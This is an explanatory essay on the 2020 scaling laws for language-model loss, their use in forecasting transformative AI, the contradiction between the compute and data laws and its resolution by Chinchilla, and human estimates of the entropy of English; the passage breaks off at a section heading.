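# From Language-Model Loss to Real-World Capability in the AI Timeline Forecasts of 2020

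## What the 2020 scaling laws measured

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers train it on a great deal of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to raise the probability it gives to the text that actually came next. In January 2020 a group at OpenAI, the San Francisco AI laboratory, reported that the error of these predictions falls along very regular curves as the model, the training text and the computing power grow. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. They appealed to people who wanted to forecast AI because computing power has a price and a history of past growth, so a curve based on it seemed as if it might help predict a date. During 2020 several writers tried to use the curves to forecast when human-level AI would arrive, or transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy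 or society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Whether the curves could carry that weight depends first on what they measure, which is narrower than how good a model is.

### Loss and its units

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the web text that OpenAI used in early 2020, a token averaged about 4.3 characters. The cross-entropy loss, or loss for short, measures how well the model predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens in a test text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

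Suppose a model is given the words "It was raining, so she" and the text continues "took an umbrella." The model gave "took" a probability of 1/16, "an" 1/4, "umbrella" 1/2 and the full stop 1/2. With logarithms to base 2, the losses on these four tokens are 4, 2, 1 and 1 bits, an average of 2 bits per token. With natural logarithms, the average is 1.39 nats, since one nat is 1.44 bits. The exponential of the loss in nats is the perplexity, which is 4 here. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step.

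A loss of zero would require certainty about every token, which ordinary text does not allow. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. The calculation does not take meaning into account. In the example, half the loss comes from "took", even though several other verbs would have fit equally well.

### Three power laws

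For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. The text came from 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted, about 23 billion tokens. They held back 660 million tokens and measured the models' loss on them. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and the position of each token.

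Three formulas fitted the results, with the loss L in nats per token:

- L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the training text
- L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is the training compute in PF-days

A PF-day is a petaflop per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Each formula applies when one resource is scarce and the others are not. The parameter formula assumes plenty of text and training that runs until the loss has nearly stopped falling. The data formula assumes a large model and training that stops as soon as the loss on held-out text stops improving. The compute formula assumes that the developer splits the compute budget optimally between model size and amount of text, and trains in batches small enough to waste no operations. A forecaster who starts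 from money or hardware therefore needs the compute formula.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 nats for the largest model in the study and, if the curve continues, 2.19 for one twice that size. That gain is small, but it is larger than the variation of about 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues reported between training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

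| Resource | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower | about 9,100 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower | about 1 million times |

These are steeply diminishing returns, but people were impressed by how predictable they were. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, and the researchers saw no bend at the upper end. Details that engineers had argued over for years mattered little. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, keeping the number of parameters fixed, the loss changed by a few percent. They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other web text. The loss there was somewhat higher than on text like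 the training data, but the gap stayed roughly constant as both losses fell.

Kaplan and colleagues did not expect the loss to follow these trends indefinitely. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so the loss has to level off above zero. Later that year, OpenAI researchers fitted curves with such a floor for images, video and mathematics in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). Kaplan and colleagues had also noticed that their laws for compute and data contradict each other at a scale well beyond the models they had trained.

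They also did not know why the curves had this shape. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without following any single molecule, and hoped someone would find the underlying mechanics. They listed as a caveat that without a theory it is hard to tell when the laws "can be trusted". *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the reason for the power law as an open question.

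*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power law in the number of preceding tokens known, before leveling off. A model's loss is an average over contexts of every length up to its maximum, and with training the loss at each length approaches the corresponding uncertainty from above. A regularity in the text can therefore produce a regularity in the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2020, when they found that a given model's loss falls as a power law in a token's position within the passage. If the derivation holds up, it would help a forecaster judge how far to extrapolate the loss trend, though it would still be a theory of loss rather than capability.

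### GPT-3 and the compute curve

The first serious test of the extrapolation came within months. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest that Kaplan and colleagues had trained. They trained eight models of different sizes on 300 billion tokens each, added six very small ones for comparison, and plotted the loss of all of them against compute. The trend continued for two more orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure from a power law. The line on their plot is

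L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), with C in PF-days.

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or 3,640 PF-days. For that much compute, the formula gives a loss of 2.57 × 0.675, or about 1.73 nats per token, which is a perplexity of 5.6.

Written in the same form, the January compute formula is 2.66 × C^(−0.050). At 3,640 PF-days it gives a loss of 1.76 nats, within two percent of the May figure. The agreement is partly luck, since Brown and colleagues used a different mixture of text, but the May result gave no reason to stop trusting the January formula.

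Loss per token is hard to compare across models, because another model may split the same text into longer or shorter tokens. It is also hard to compare with human experiments, in which people usually guess letters. Bits per character makes both comparisons easier. Dividing 1.73 nats per token by 0.693, the number of nats in a bit, gives 2.50 bits per token, and dividing that by 4.3 characters per token gives about 0.58 bits per character. The 4.3 comes from the Reddit-linked pages, which made up only part of GPT-3's training text. If the true figure for the whole mixture were 4.0, the result would be 0.62, so the second decimal is unreliable.

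Mixing up units of loss can distort a forecast. The pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern Branwen mixed them up in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), one of the most widely read responses to GPT-3, when he wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73. The first figure is in bits, because he calculated it from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 with a base-2 logarithm, while the second is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.30, which is also what the January law gives for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the loss fell by about a quarter. Even this comparison is rough, since the two figures come from different test texts. The correction doesn't weaken Branwen's case for scaling, and if anything it makes a given fall in loss look more consequential, because a smaller fall accompanied the same jump in what the model could do.

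### From a loss to a date

Suppose, then, that someone in 2020 knew exactly what loss any amount of compute would buy. To turn that into a forecast of transformative AI they would have needed a chain with four links:

1. Compute to loss: how well a model trained with a given budget predicts text.
2. Loss to abilities: what a model with that loss can do, such as prove a theorem or find the bug in a program.
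3. Abilities to useful work: whether a system that does those things in a test can also do them as part of somebody's job, with all the context and checking that the job involves.
4. Work to a date: when someone will pay for the necessary compute, and how soon the results will spread through the economy.

Researchers had measured a law only for the step from compute to loss. By the middle of 2020 they also had a good deal of evidence about abilities, but no formula for predicting them.

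Most of that evidence came from Brown and colleagues. To address the worry that a falling loss might only reflect the model picking up quirks of its training text, they tested all eight models on dozens of language tasks. Scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with model size, which supports the idea that lower loss brings more ability. But the results didn't establish how much ability a given drop in loss would bring, and this was hard to work out because GPT-3, with a single loss, did very well on some tasks and very badly on others. They tested it few-shot, meaning with a handful of solved examples in the prompt and no further training. It scored 86% on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, against a previous best of 68%. It scored 51%, about chance, when judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and it restored words spelled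 backwards 0.4% of the time.

Some of this spread had little to do with prediction. Branwen blamed much of the failure to unscramble words on the tokenizer, which gives the model chunks of words rather than individual letters. He also argued that nothing in GPT-3's published scores on standard tests would have led a reader to expect the jokes, poems and mostly working JavaScript tutorials it produced. If he was right, even a perfect formula for predicting test scores from loss would have missed part of what the model could do.

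*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* also tested image-prediction models after further training to classify photographs. Classification error kept falling smoothly with scale even where the original prediction loss had begun to level off. Someone watching only the loss would have concluded that bigger models brought no further gains, and would have missed the improvement in classification, which matters more to most users than prediction loss.

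Kaplan and colleagues were more careful on this point than some who later used their curves. Their paper closes by leaving open, as a question for future work, whether further improvement in the loss would carry over to relevant language tasks. It then warns that "the smooth improvements in language model loss may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and compares this to economic growth, where the steady total doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. If lower loss fails to carry over, a timeline based on the curve will be too short, but if abilities arrive in jumps beneath a smooth curve, they may arrive well before a forecaster using the curve expects them.

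Brown and colleagues also noted that the training objective "weights every token equally" and does not account for which predictions matter most. They suggested that a useful system, such as a virtual assistant, might be better described as taking actions toward a goal than as making predictions, and they expected scaling up prediction alone to run into limits eventually. This caveat applies to useful work as much as to abilities. Their proposed remedies included learning from human judgments and reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, but the compute formula includes neither.

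Branwen's uncertainty is more telling because he believed in scaling. In his essay, he argued that large, simple networks trained on enough data would keep gaining in intelligence, and he ridiculed the experts who had doubted it. But he could not answer his own question, "How do we predict what emerges when?" He calculated that a further thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss to about 1.24 nats if the curve held, but he did not know what such a model would be able to do and knew of nobody who did. As far as he knew, nobody had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. In December 2020 he added a note that almost no researcher had been willing to go on record about which specific abilities models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have, or at what size the missing abilities would appear.

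## The point where two loss curves cross

Forecasters had no way to turn losses into abilities, but they could look for a point where the loss curve had to end. Kaplan and colleagues had identified a possible end point in January 2020. Two of their scaling laws contradict each other when extended far enough, and they estimated that this happens at about 10⁴ PF-days of compute, with a model of about 10¹² parameters, about 10¹² tokens of text and a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. They suggested that transformers might by then have learned everything that text can teach them. If so, the scaling curve would end at a roughly known amount of compute, and GPT-3 came close to that point within months.

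### How the contradiction arises

The data law predicts loss from the amount of text and the compute law predicts it from the amount of compute, so comparing them requires knowing how much text an optimal training run uses for a given amount of compute.

According to Kaplan and colleagues, it uses surprisingly little. They found that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model, with the number of parameters growing as

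N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × C^0.73, with C in PF-days.

For a given budget, the choice of N settles how many tokens the model can train on. If the model sees each token only once, the text grows as

D = 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27.

With ten times the compute, a developer following this recipe trains a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had also measured how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training text that don't carry over to new text. That amount grows with compute, C, as C^0.54, or 3.5 times for every tenfold increase. A developer can't keep increasing parameters as C^0.73 and fresh text as C^0.54, because doing both would require compute to grow as C^1.27, faster than C itself. So models built to the recipe end up with too little text for their size, even though no passage is repeated in training.

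Putting the recipe's amount of text into the data law gives the lowest loss that the recipe allows:

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / (2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27))^0.095 = 2.12 × C^(−0.026)

The loss predicted by the compute law, 2.66 × C^(−0.050), starts higher than the limit but falls about twice as fast, so it eventually drops below it. The figures below come from the published constants.

| Compute (PF-days) | Text the recipe uses (tokens) | Loss the compute law predicts | Lowest loss the data law allows |
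|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

At a million PF-days, the compute law predicts a loss of 1.33 nats, but the data law predicts that no model can get below 1.49 nats with the amount of text used, so the two predictions can't both be right. Setting the two expressions equal puts the crossing at about 11,000 PF-days, 1.2 × 10¹² parameters and 1.67 nats, which matches the published compute, size and loss. The amount of text at the crossing is 2.5 × 10¹¹ tokens, a quarter of the published figure.

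### Why nobody could say exactly where it was

Kaplan and colleagues warned that their numbers for the crossing could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Their paper contains two versions of the rule for text, which put the crossing in different places. The version above comes from an appendix. The main text gives 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where the model sizes imply a coefficient of about 2.2 × 10¹⁰. Using the main text's version moves the crossing to about 110,000 PF-days and 1.49 nats.

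This is because the two lines are nearly parallel. The ratio between them changes by only 6% over a tenfold increase in compute, so a 6% error in the height of either line moves the crossing by a factor of ten. Doubling the amount of text changes one coefficient by a factor of two, which lowers the data limit by slightly more than 6% and moves the crossing about fifteenfold. The next table shows where the crossing falls after a few small changes to the inputs, with the other constants unchanged.

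| Inputs | Crossing (PF-days) | Loss at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix rule for text | 11,000 | 1.67 |
| Main-text rule for text | 110,000 | 1.49 |
| Appendix rule, with the compute line from the GPT-3 paper | 5,700 | 1.70 |
| Appendix rule, exponent for model size 5% higher | 3,500 | 1.77 |
| Appendix rule, exponent for model size 5% lower | 53,000 | 1.54 |

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, OpenAI researchers found the same problem in models that predict images. They also shifted the exponent for model size by 5% and concluded that projections of the crossing are extremely sensitive to that exponent. They pointed out that some crossing was inevitable. Power laws are straight lines on a logarithmic plot, and two straight lines with different slopes always meet somewhere, so a crossing alone is not evidence about language.

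In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues described the crossing as "still many orders of magnitude away in both compute and model size." That was fair for their own experiments, but in May GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days came within a factor of three of the published crossing. Their compute variable assumes very small training batches, and a run at the batch size they recommended needs twice as many operations. If GPT-3 trained at that size, it fell short of the crossing by a factor of five or six. One row of the table puts the crossing slightly below GPT-3. Branwen had just argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3's huge increase in size had not brought the diminishing returns many people expected, but this calculation suggested they might begin with the next model.

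### A breakdown of the laws, or the limit of text

Kaplan and colleagues thought the most obvious interpretation of the crossing was that their scaling laws break down there or earlier. They also conjectured that if models can't grow beyond this size without needing text to grow much faster, they may by then have extracted "all of the reliable information available in natural language data." The loss at the crossing would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of text, the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor, and transformers would reach their best possible performance at around a trillion parameters.

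That conjecture also assumes, among other things, that both laws stay accurate up to the point where at least one of them fails. If the compute law had already begun to bend at 1,000 PF-days, the calculated crossing would have no special significance.

For the conjecture to hold, more text would also have to stop helping. But the loss predicted by the data law falls well below 1.7 nats, reaching 1.17 at 10¹³ tokens. A developer runs into the limit at 1.7 only by following the recipe, which adds text slowly, and can avoid it by gathering text faster. The conjecture therefore assumes that the recipe remains the best use of compute at untested scales, and that the data law flattens just where the recipe catches up with it. Kaplan and colleagues gave no reason to expect the law to flatten there.

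Finally, entropy is a property of the text, but the crossing also depends on the network and how it is trained. A better training method could lower both curves and move the crossing, even on the same text. For the conjecture to hold, the curves would have to cross at the same loss under every good method.

I think the image experiments in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* settle the logical point, but not for language.

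In those experiments the researchers directly estimated the floor for a 16×16-pixel image at about 2,013 nats from the data trend and 2,023 from the compute trend. They subtracted these floors and plotted only the loss that better models could still remove. Even so, the extrapolated lines crossed at a point where the models would have had more to learn, so for images the loss at the crossing is not the entropy.

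A thought experiment in the January paper supports the same conclusion. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding random tokens to every passage, which would raise the loss by a constant but leave the curves crossing at the same amount of compute. They suggested that the crossing might therefore be meaningful even if the loss leveled off first. But if ordinary text also has a loss floor, the same reasoning implies that the loss at the crossing is above that floor by the amount the model has left to learn.

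### Learning nearly everything at first sight

By October 2020 the OpenAI researchers had a better explanation of what might happen. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* compares the data law with learning curves, which track a model's loss as it works through its training text for the first time. The curve must lie above the data law at any number of tokens, because the law gives the lowest loss that any amount of training on those tokens can reach. Small models' curves stay far above it because these models miss much of what the text contains on the first pass and would need to train on it again, while larger models' curves come closer.

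According to the October account, models up to roughly GPT-3's size learned inefficiently from text, like a student who must read a textbook three times to understand it. Increasing their size lowered the loss so effectively because it reduced this waste. Near the crossing, models learn almost everything they can from a single pass, and a second pass through the same text brings nothing. The learning curves merge with the data law, and from then on the loss falls only as fast as additional text allows. The compute law therefore bends and doesn't contradict the data law.

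The researchers called this a plausible hypothesis but said they were not certain. They had some evidence for language, because when they plotted GPT-3's learning curves next to the data law, the largest model came closest to it. For GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, the data law gives a loss of 1.64 nats. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 is less than 6% above that, whereas the gap at 1 PF-day is 25%. The comparison is approximate because the data law came from somewhat different text and from models that saw passages half as long. The researchers estimated the resulting error at about 2% of the loss.

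Some readers quickly predicted that if text was about to become the limit, scaling on text alone would not stay productive much past GPT-3. The filtered web crawl that supplied most of GPT-3's training text held 410 billion tokens, and they doubted that anyone could assemble an equally varied dataset ten or a hundred times the size. They thought a noticeably smarter successor would have to learn from images and other material as well. They expected developers to spend less of each additional dollar on bigger models and more on bigger datasets, but they did not think the limit on text refuted scaling. They also allowed that the October hypothesis could be wrong.

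Others replied that this took too narrow a view of text. GitHub, the code-sharing site, also holds bug reports, arguments, documentation and banned books uploaded to get around censors, so a model trained on it would learn about much more than programming. Developers could also choose their text more carefully, for instance by dropping passages that a small model already predicts easily. The skeptics answered that a general web crawl includes subjects no researcher would think to look for, while someone has to find each specialized collection by hand. The disagreement was now about how much good text exists, which loss curves don't measure.

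### Chinchilla changes the recipe

In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, undercut the premise that optimal training adds text slowly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance between size and text in three ways:

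- They followed models of fixed size through training and picked out whichever had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes with each, and located the size with the lowest loss.
- They fitted a single formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the final losses from both sets of experiments.

The three estimates of the exponent for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 recipe. The estimates for the amount of text were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54, compared with 0.27. By these new estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text.

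To check this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had spent on Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla predicted every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts, better than Gopher did, and it scored 67.6% on the exam-style questions of the MMLU benchmark, where Gopher had scored 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues cautioned that Chinchilla, with four times as much training text, was more likely to have seen some of the test passages before, so they gave the exam questions more weight. They also had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

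Putting Chinchilla's amounts of text into the two 2020 laws moves the crossing from 10⁴ PF-days to around 10³⁸. If text grows with compute as C^0.50, the limit set by the data law falls as C^(−0.0475), almost exactly parallel to the compute law. With the third method's exponent of 0.54, the lines never meet at larger budgets. This calculation mixes constants from two different studies, so 10³⁸ is not a forecast, but it shows how heavily the 2020 crossing depended on text growing slowly with compute.

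Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also can't produce this kind of contradiction. For an infinitely large model, the term A/N^α falls to zero and leaves E + B/D^β, which is always lower than the loss of a finite model trained on the same text. The 2020 contradiction was possible because the compute law and the data law came from separate fits. E, the formula's floor, is 1.69 nats, close to the 1.7 at the old crossing, but it comes from different text and a different tokenizer, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

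*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, written two months after the Chinchilla paper, plots the 2020 compute law and the Chinchilla law together. The two are similar over some range and then diverge. At 10²⁸ operations, the note's formulas give a loss of 1.05 nats under the 2020 law and 1.75 under the Chinchilla law. A forecaster who had extended the 2020 line would have expected far more improvement than the newer law predicts.

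The October hypothesis was right about the need for more text, but it included a switch near GPT-3. According to the Chinchilla result, text and parameters should have grown together all along. GPT-3 was already far too large for its training text, with fewer than two tokens per parameter compared with Chinchilla's 20.

### Where the old exponent came from

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 0.73 figure to how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which controls how much a model is adjusted at each training step. Developers usually lower it toward the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model, so shorter runs performed worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

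Two studies from 2024 accepted the second point but found other causes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) compared how the two groups counted parameters. The 2020 count left out the embeddings, the parameters that encode the vocabulary and token positions. Embeddings are a very small share of a large model's parameters, but they make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models in the 2020 size range and counted parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had. The exponent came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published fit of the formula they used. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when counting all parameters and 0.74 when leaving out the embeddings.

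Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, went at it experimentally, with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the 2020 setup and then corrected one thing at a time. On a large set of web pages, the exponent for model size began at 0.84 and changed as follows:

1. Counting the operations in the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for every token, brought the exponent down to 0.71. Leaving them out had understated the cost of the smallest models by roughly 90%.
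2. Shortening the warmup brought it to 0.60. Developers raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and the 2020 warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models had to get through more text than was good for them just to reach the end of it.
3. Matching the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run brought it only to 0.57.
4. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and another optimizer setting for each model size, without any decay, brought it to 0.50.

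The third step counts against Hoffmann and colleagues' own explanation, because the Chinchilla result appeared without the decay they had thought important. The two 2024 studies also disagree about how much of the gap the way of counting explains. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to it, while Porian and colleagues attribute less than half. They differ partly because they started from different figures. Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, which Kaplan and colleagues had already adjusted for batch size, while Porian and colleagues began with the unadjusted 0.88.

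They agree that small models in the 2020 experiments appeared to need more text than they really did, which made the need for text seem to grow slowly with model size. Pearce and Song traced part of the slope of the 2020 compute curve to the same counting method and small scale, and to the missing loss floor. So the crossing came from extending two lines by several orders of magnitude when the measurements had skewed both slopes.

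Later work has mostly kept the equal growth of model size and training text but treats the ratio between them as less fixed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if α and β are equal, the optimal number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on compute. It equals 20 when α is 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A. A different kind of text could have a different B, and therefore a different ratio. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have confirmed roughly equal growth, but that one of them found a lower optimal number of tokens per parameter for higher-quality text.

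The formula is still open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) keeps Chinchilla's exponents but returns to the 2020 way of combining model size and the amount of training text, in which shortages of the two interact instead of adding up. When both laws were fitted to one full set of training runs, their errors in the furthest extrapolations were similar, at 2.32 for the new law and 2.46 for Chinchilla's. With an L-shaped selection of the same runs, the errors were 1.57 for the new law and 9.82 for Chinchilla's. A far extrapolation can therefore depend heavily on which runs are used to fit the law.

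### Training runs beyond the crossing

The Chinchilla scaling law removed the contradiction but made the practical shortage of text worse. At the compute of the published crossing, the recommended model now has about 80 billion parameters and trains on 1.8 trillion tokens, instead of a trillion parameters and 240 billion tokens. A trillion-parameter model should now train on 21.2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 150 times the compute at the crossing. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 216 trillion tokens for a model with ten trillion parameters.

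The readers who worried about the supply of text in 2020 were therefore right that it would become a central constraint, but they underestimated how much developers could find. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than three times the size of the web crawl they had thought was close to the limit. Running out of text is still a concern. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes a model as learning ever rarer and more complicated patterns until it has no capacity left, the training signal becomes so noisy that it forgets as fast as it learns, or there is no new text. Developers can also have models write more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, lists model collapse among the risks of this practice, meaning a loss of quality and variety when models learn from the output of other models.

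Meanwhile, training compute passed the crossing. Gopher used about 6,700 PF-days. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, used about 9,900, almost exactly the compute at the published crossing, and was fairly close to the old recipe. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 230,000 PF-days. That is about 23 times the compute at the published crossing and about twice the compute at the later crossing implied by the main-text rule.

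GPT-4's compute doesn't refute either interpretation of the crossing. It is almost a matter of logic that the laws break down, because if two formulas contradict each other, at least one must fail, whatever anyone builds afterwards. A large run could show which one failed only if it followed the 2020 recipe and its developer published the loss. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much text it was trained on, and by 2023 developers had good reason to abandon that recipe.

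The conjecture about entropy concerns how well a transformer can predict text, so testing it requires measurements of loss. Training compute doesn't measure loss, and a model can get better at exam questions while its average loss barely moves. The Chinchilla experiments provide more relevant evidence. Chinchilla predicted all but two parts of the Pile better than Jurassic-1, a model with nearly the same size and amount of training text as GPT-3. This makes it harder to believe that the entropy of text is 1.7 nats, because GPT-3, with a loss of 1.73, would then have had almost no room to improve. But given the tenfold uncertainty about where the curves cross, they could cross well beyond GPT-3, at a loss nearer 1.5. Refuting the conjecture outright would take a transformer whose loss on the original 2020 test text, counted in the same tokens, is clearly below 1.5.

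## Estimating the entropy of text

Under the January 2020 compute law, loss keeps falling toward zero as compute grows. With enough compute, the law predicts a loss of 0.1 nats per token, which would require a model that typically gives about 90% probability to the next token of web text. No amount of compute can achieve that, so the curve has to level off, and it can't fall below the entropy of the text. A forecaster who knew that entropy could work out how much further the loss could fall.

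The crossing of the two laws gave at best an indirect guess at the entropy of text. Two more direct methods were to measure how well people predict text and to fit a loss curve with a floor.

### Guessing the next letter

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon treated the entropy of English as the limit of a series of estimates, each taking more of the preceding text into account. If all 26 letters were equally likely, the uncertainty about the next letter would be 4.70 bits. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to 4.14 bits, also knowing the preceding letter reduces it to 3.56, and knowing the preceding two reduces it to about 3.3. The published frequency tables went no further, so Shannon turned to people, since anyone who speaks English implicitly knows a great deal about its statistics.

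Shannon's subject saw part of a passage and guessed the next letter, trying again until the guess was right. The space counted as a 27th letter. In one run of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and needed more than five guesses for only 8. For the main experiment, Shannon drew a hundred samples of fifteen letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the subject consult frequency tables and a dictionary. In an additional test, the subject knew the preceding 100 letters and was right on the first guess 80 times out of 100.

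Shannon realized that the list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text. If the subject had an identical twin who would make exactly the same guesses, the twin could reconstruct the passage from the list alone by making the listed number of guesses at each letter. The entropy of the text is therefore the entropy of the list, which is easier to study because most of its entries are 1.

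The frequencies of the guess numbers don't determine the entropy, but they limit it from both sides. If q₁ is the share of letters guessed on the first try, q₂ the share guessed on the second, and so on, the bounds are

- upper bound: −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ
- lower bound: Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i

If the first guess is right 75% of the time and the second guess is right otherwise, the entropy still depends on how difficulty varies between letters. If every letter is equally hard, with a 75% chance of one letter and a 25% chance of another, the entropy is 0.81 bits per letter. If half the letters are certain and the other half are a coin toss between two, it is 0.5 bits. The formulas return exactly these two values. Real text lies between them. Its letters aren't all equally hard, since those at the start of a word are harder to guess than others, as the data-compression researcher Mahoney points out,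 but they also don't divide neatly into certainties and even choices.

With 100 letters known, Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, and he estimated the entropy at about one bit. But he had little data. His upper bound rises from 2.2 to 2.8 bits when the subject knows one more letter, which is impossible for an ideal predictor. He also smoothed the counts, and in Mahoney's figures for one set of them, smoothing alone raises the upper bound from 1.24 to 1.43. Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor, but he argued from rough calculations that it was loose enough to make up for his subject's mistakes.

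*Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* tested where the true figure falls between the bounds by having a compression program, whose probabilities are known exactly, play the guessing game on Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*. Over the full novel, the bounds were 1.42 and 2.45 bits, and the program's actual figure was 2.06, a little over 60% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. The same position between Shannon's bounds would be about 1.04 bits. On shorter extracts, the actual figure was closer to the upper bound, and the shortest would imply about 1.2 bits. These estimates assume that a person's uncertainty is distributed like the program's, but they suggest that Shannon's lower bound is well below the entropy he was measuring.

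### Betting on the next letter

Shannon's two bounds would stay apart however many guesses he collected, because guesses reveal only the order in which a person ranks the letters. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, asked their subjects to bet instead. At each letter, a subject divided all of their capital among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the correct one paid 27 for 1. A subject who had put a fraction p of the money on the right letter then had 27p times as much as before. If Sₙ is the capital after n letters, starting from 1, the entropy estimate is

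H = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

A bettor who spreads the money evenly neither gains nor loses, and the estimate stays at 4.75 bits. At 1.3 bits per letter, the capital grows about elevenfold with every letter. If the bettor knew the true probabilities, the estimate would converge on the entropy, but real bettors misjudge them somewhat and win less, so the estimate comes out too high.

Cover and King estimated about 1.3 bits. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, report an upper bound of 1.25 bits for the text Shannon used. Levitin and Reingold (1994) returned to the guessing method and refined both of Shannon's bounds, treating the lower one as a linear programming problem.

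These experiments give a dependable upper bound on the entropy of text, because people predict imperfectly. But a forecaster who wants to estimate the lowest loss a model could reach needs a lower bound. Some forecasts in 2020 used a figure of 0.7 bits per character for human performance. A model that reached it could still have had room to improve, because a person's score can be higher than the entropy of the text.

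### Fitting a floor to the loss curve

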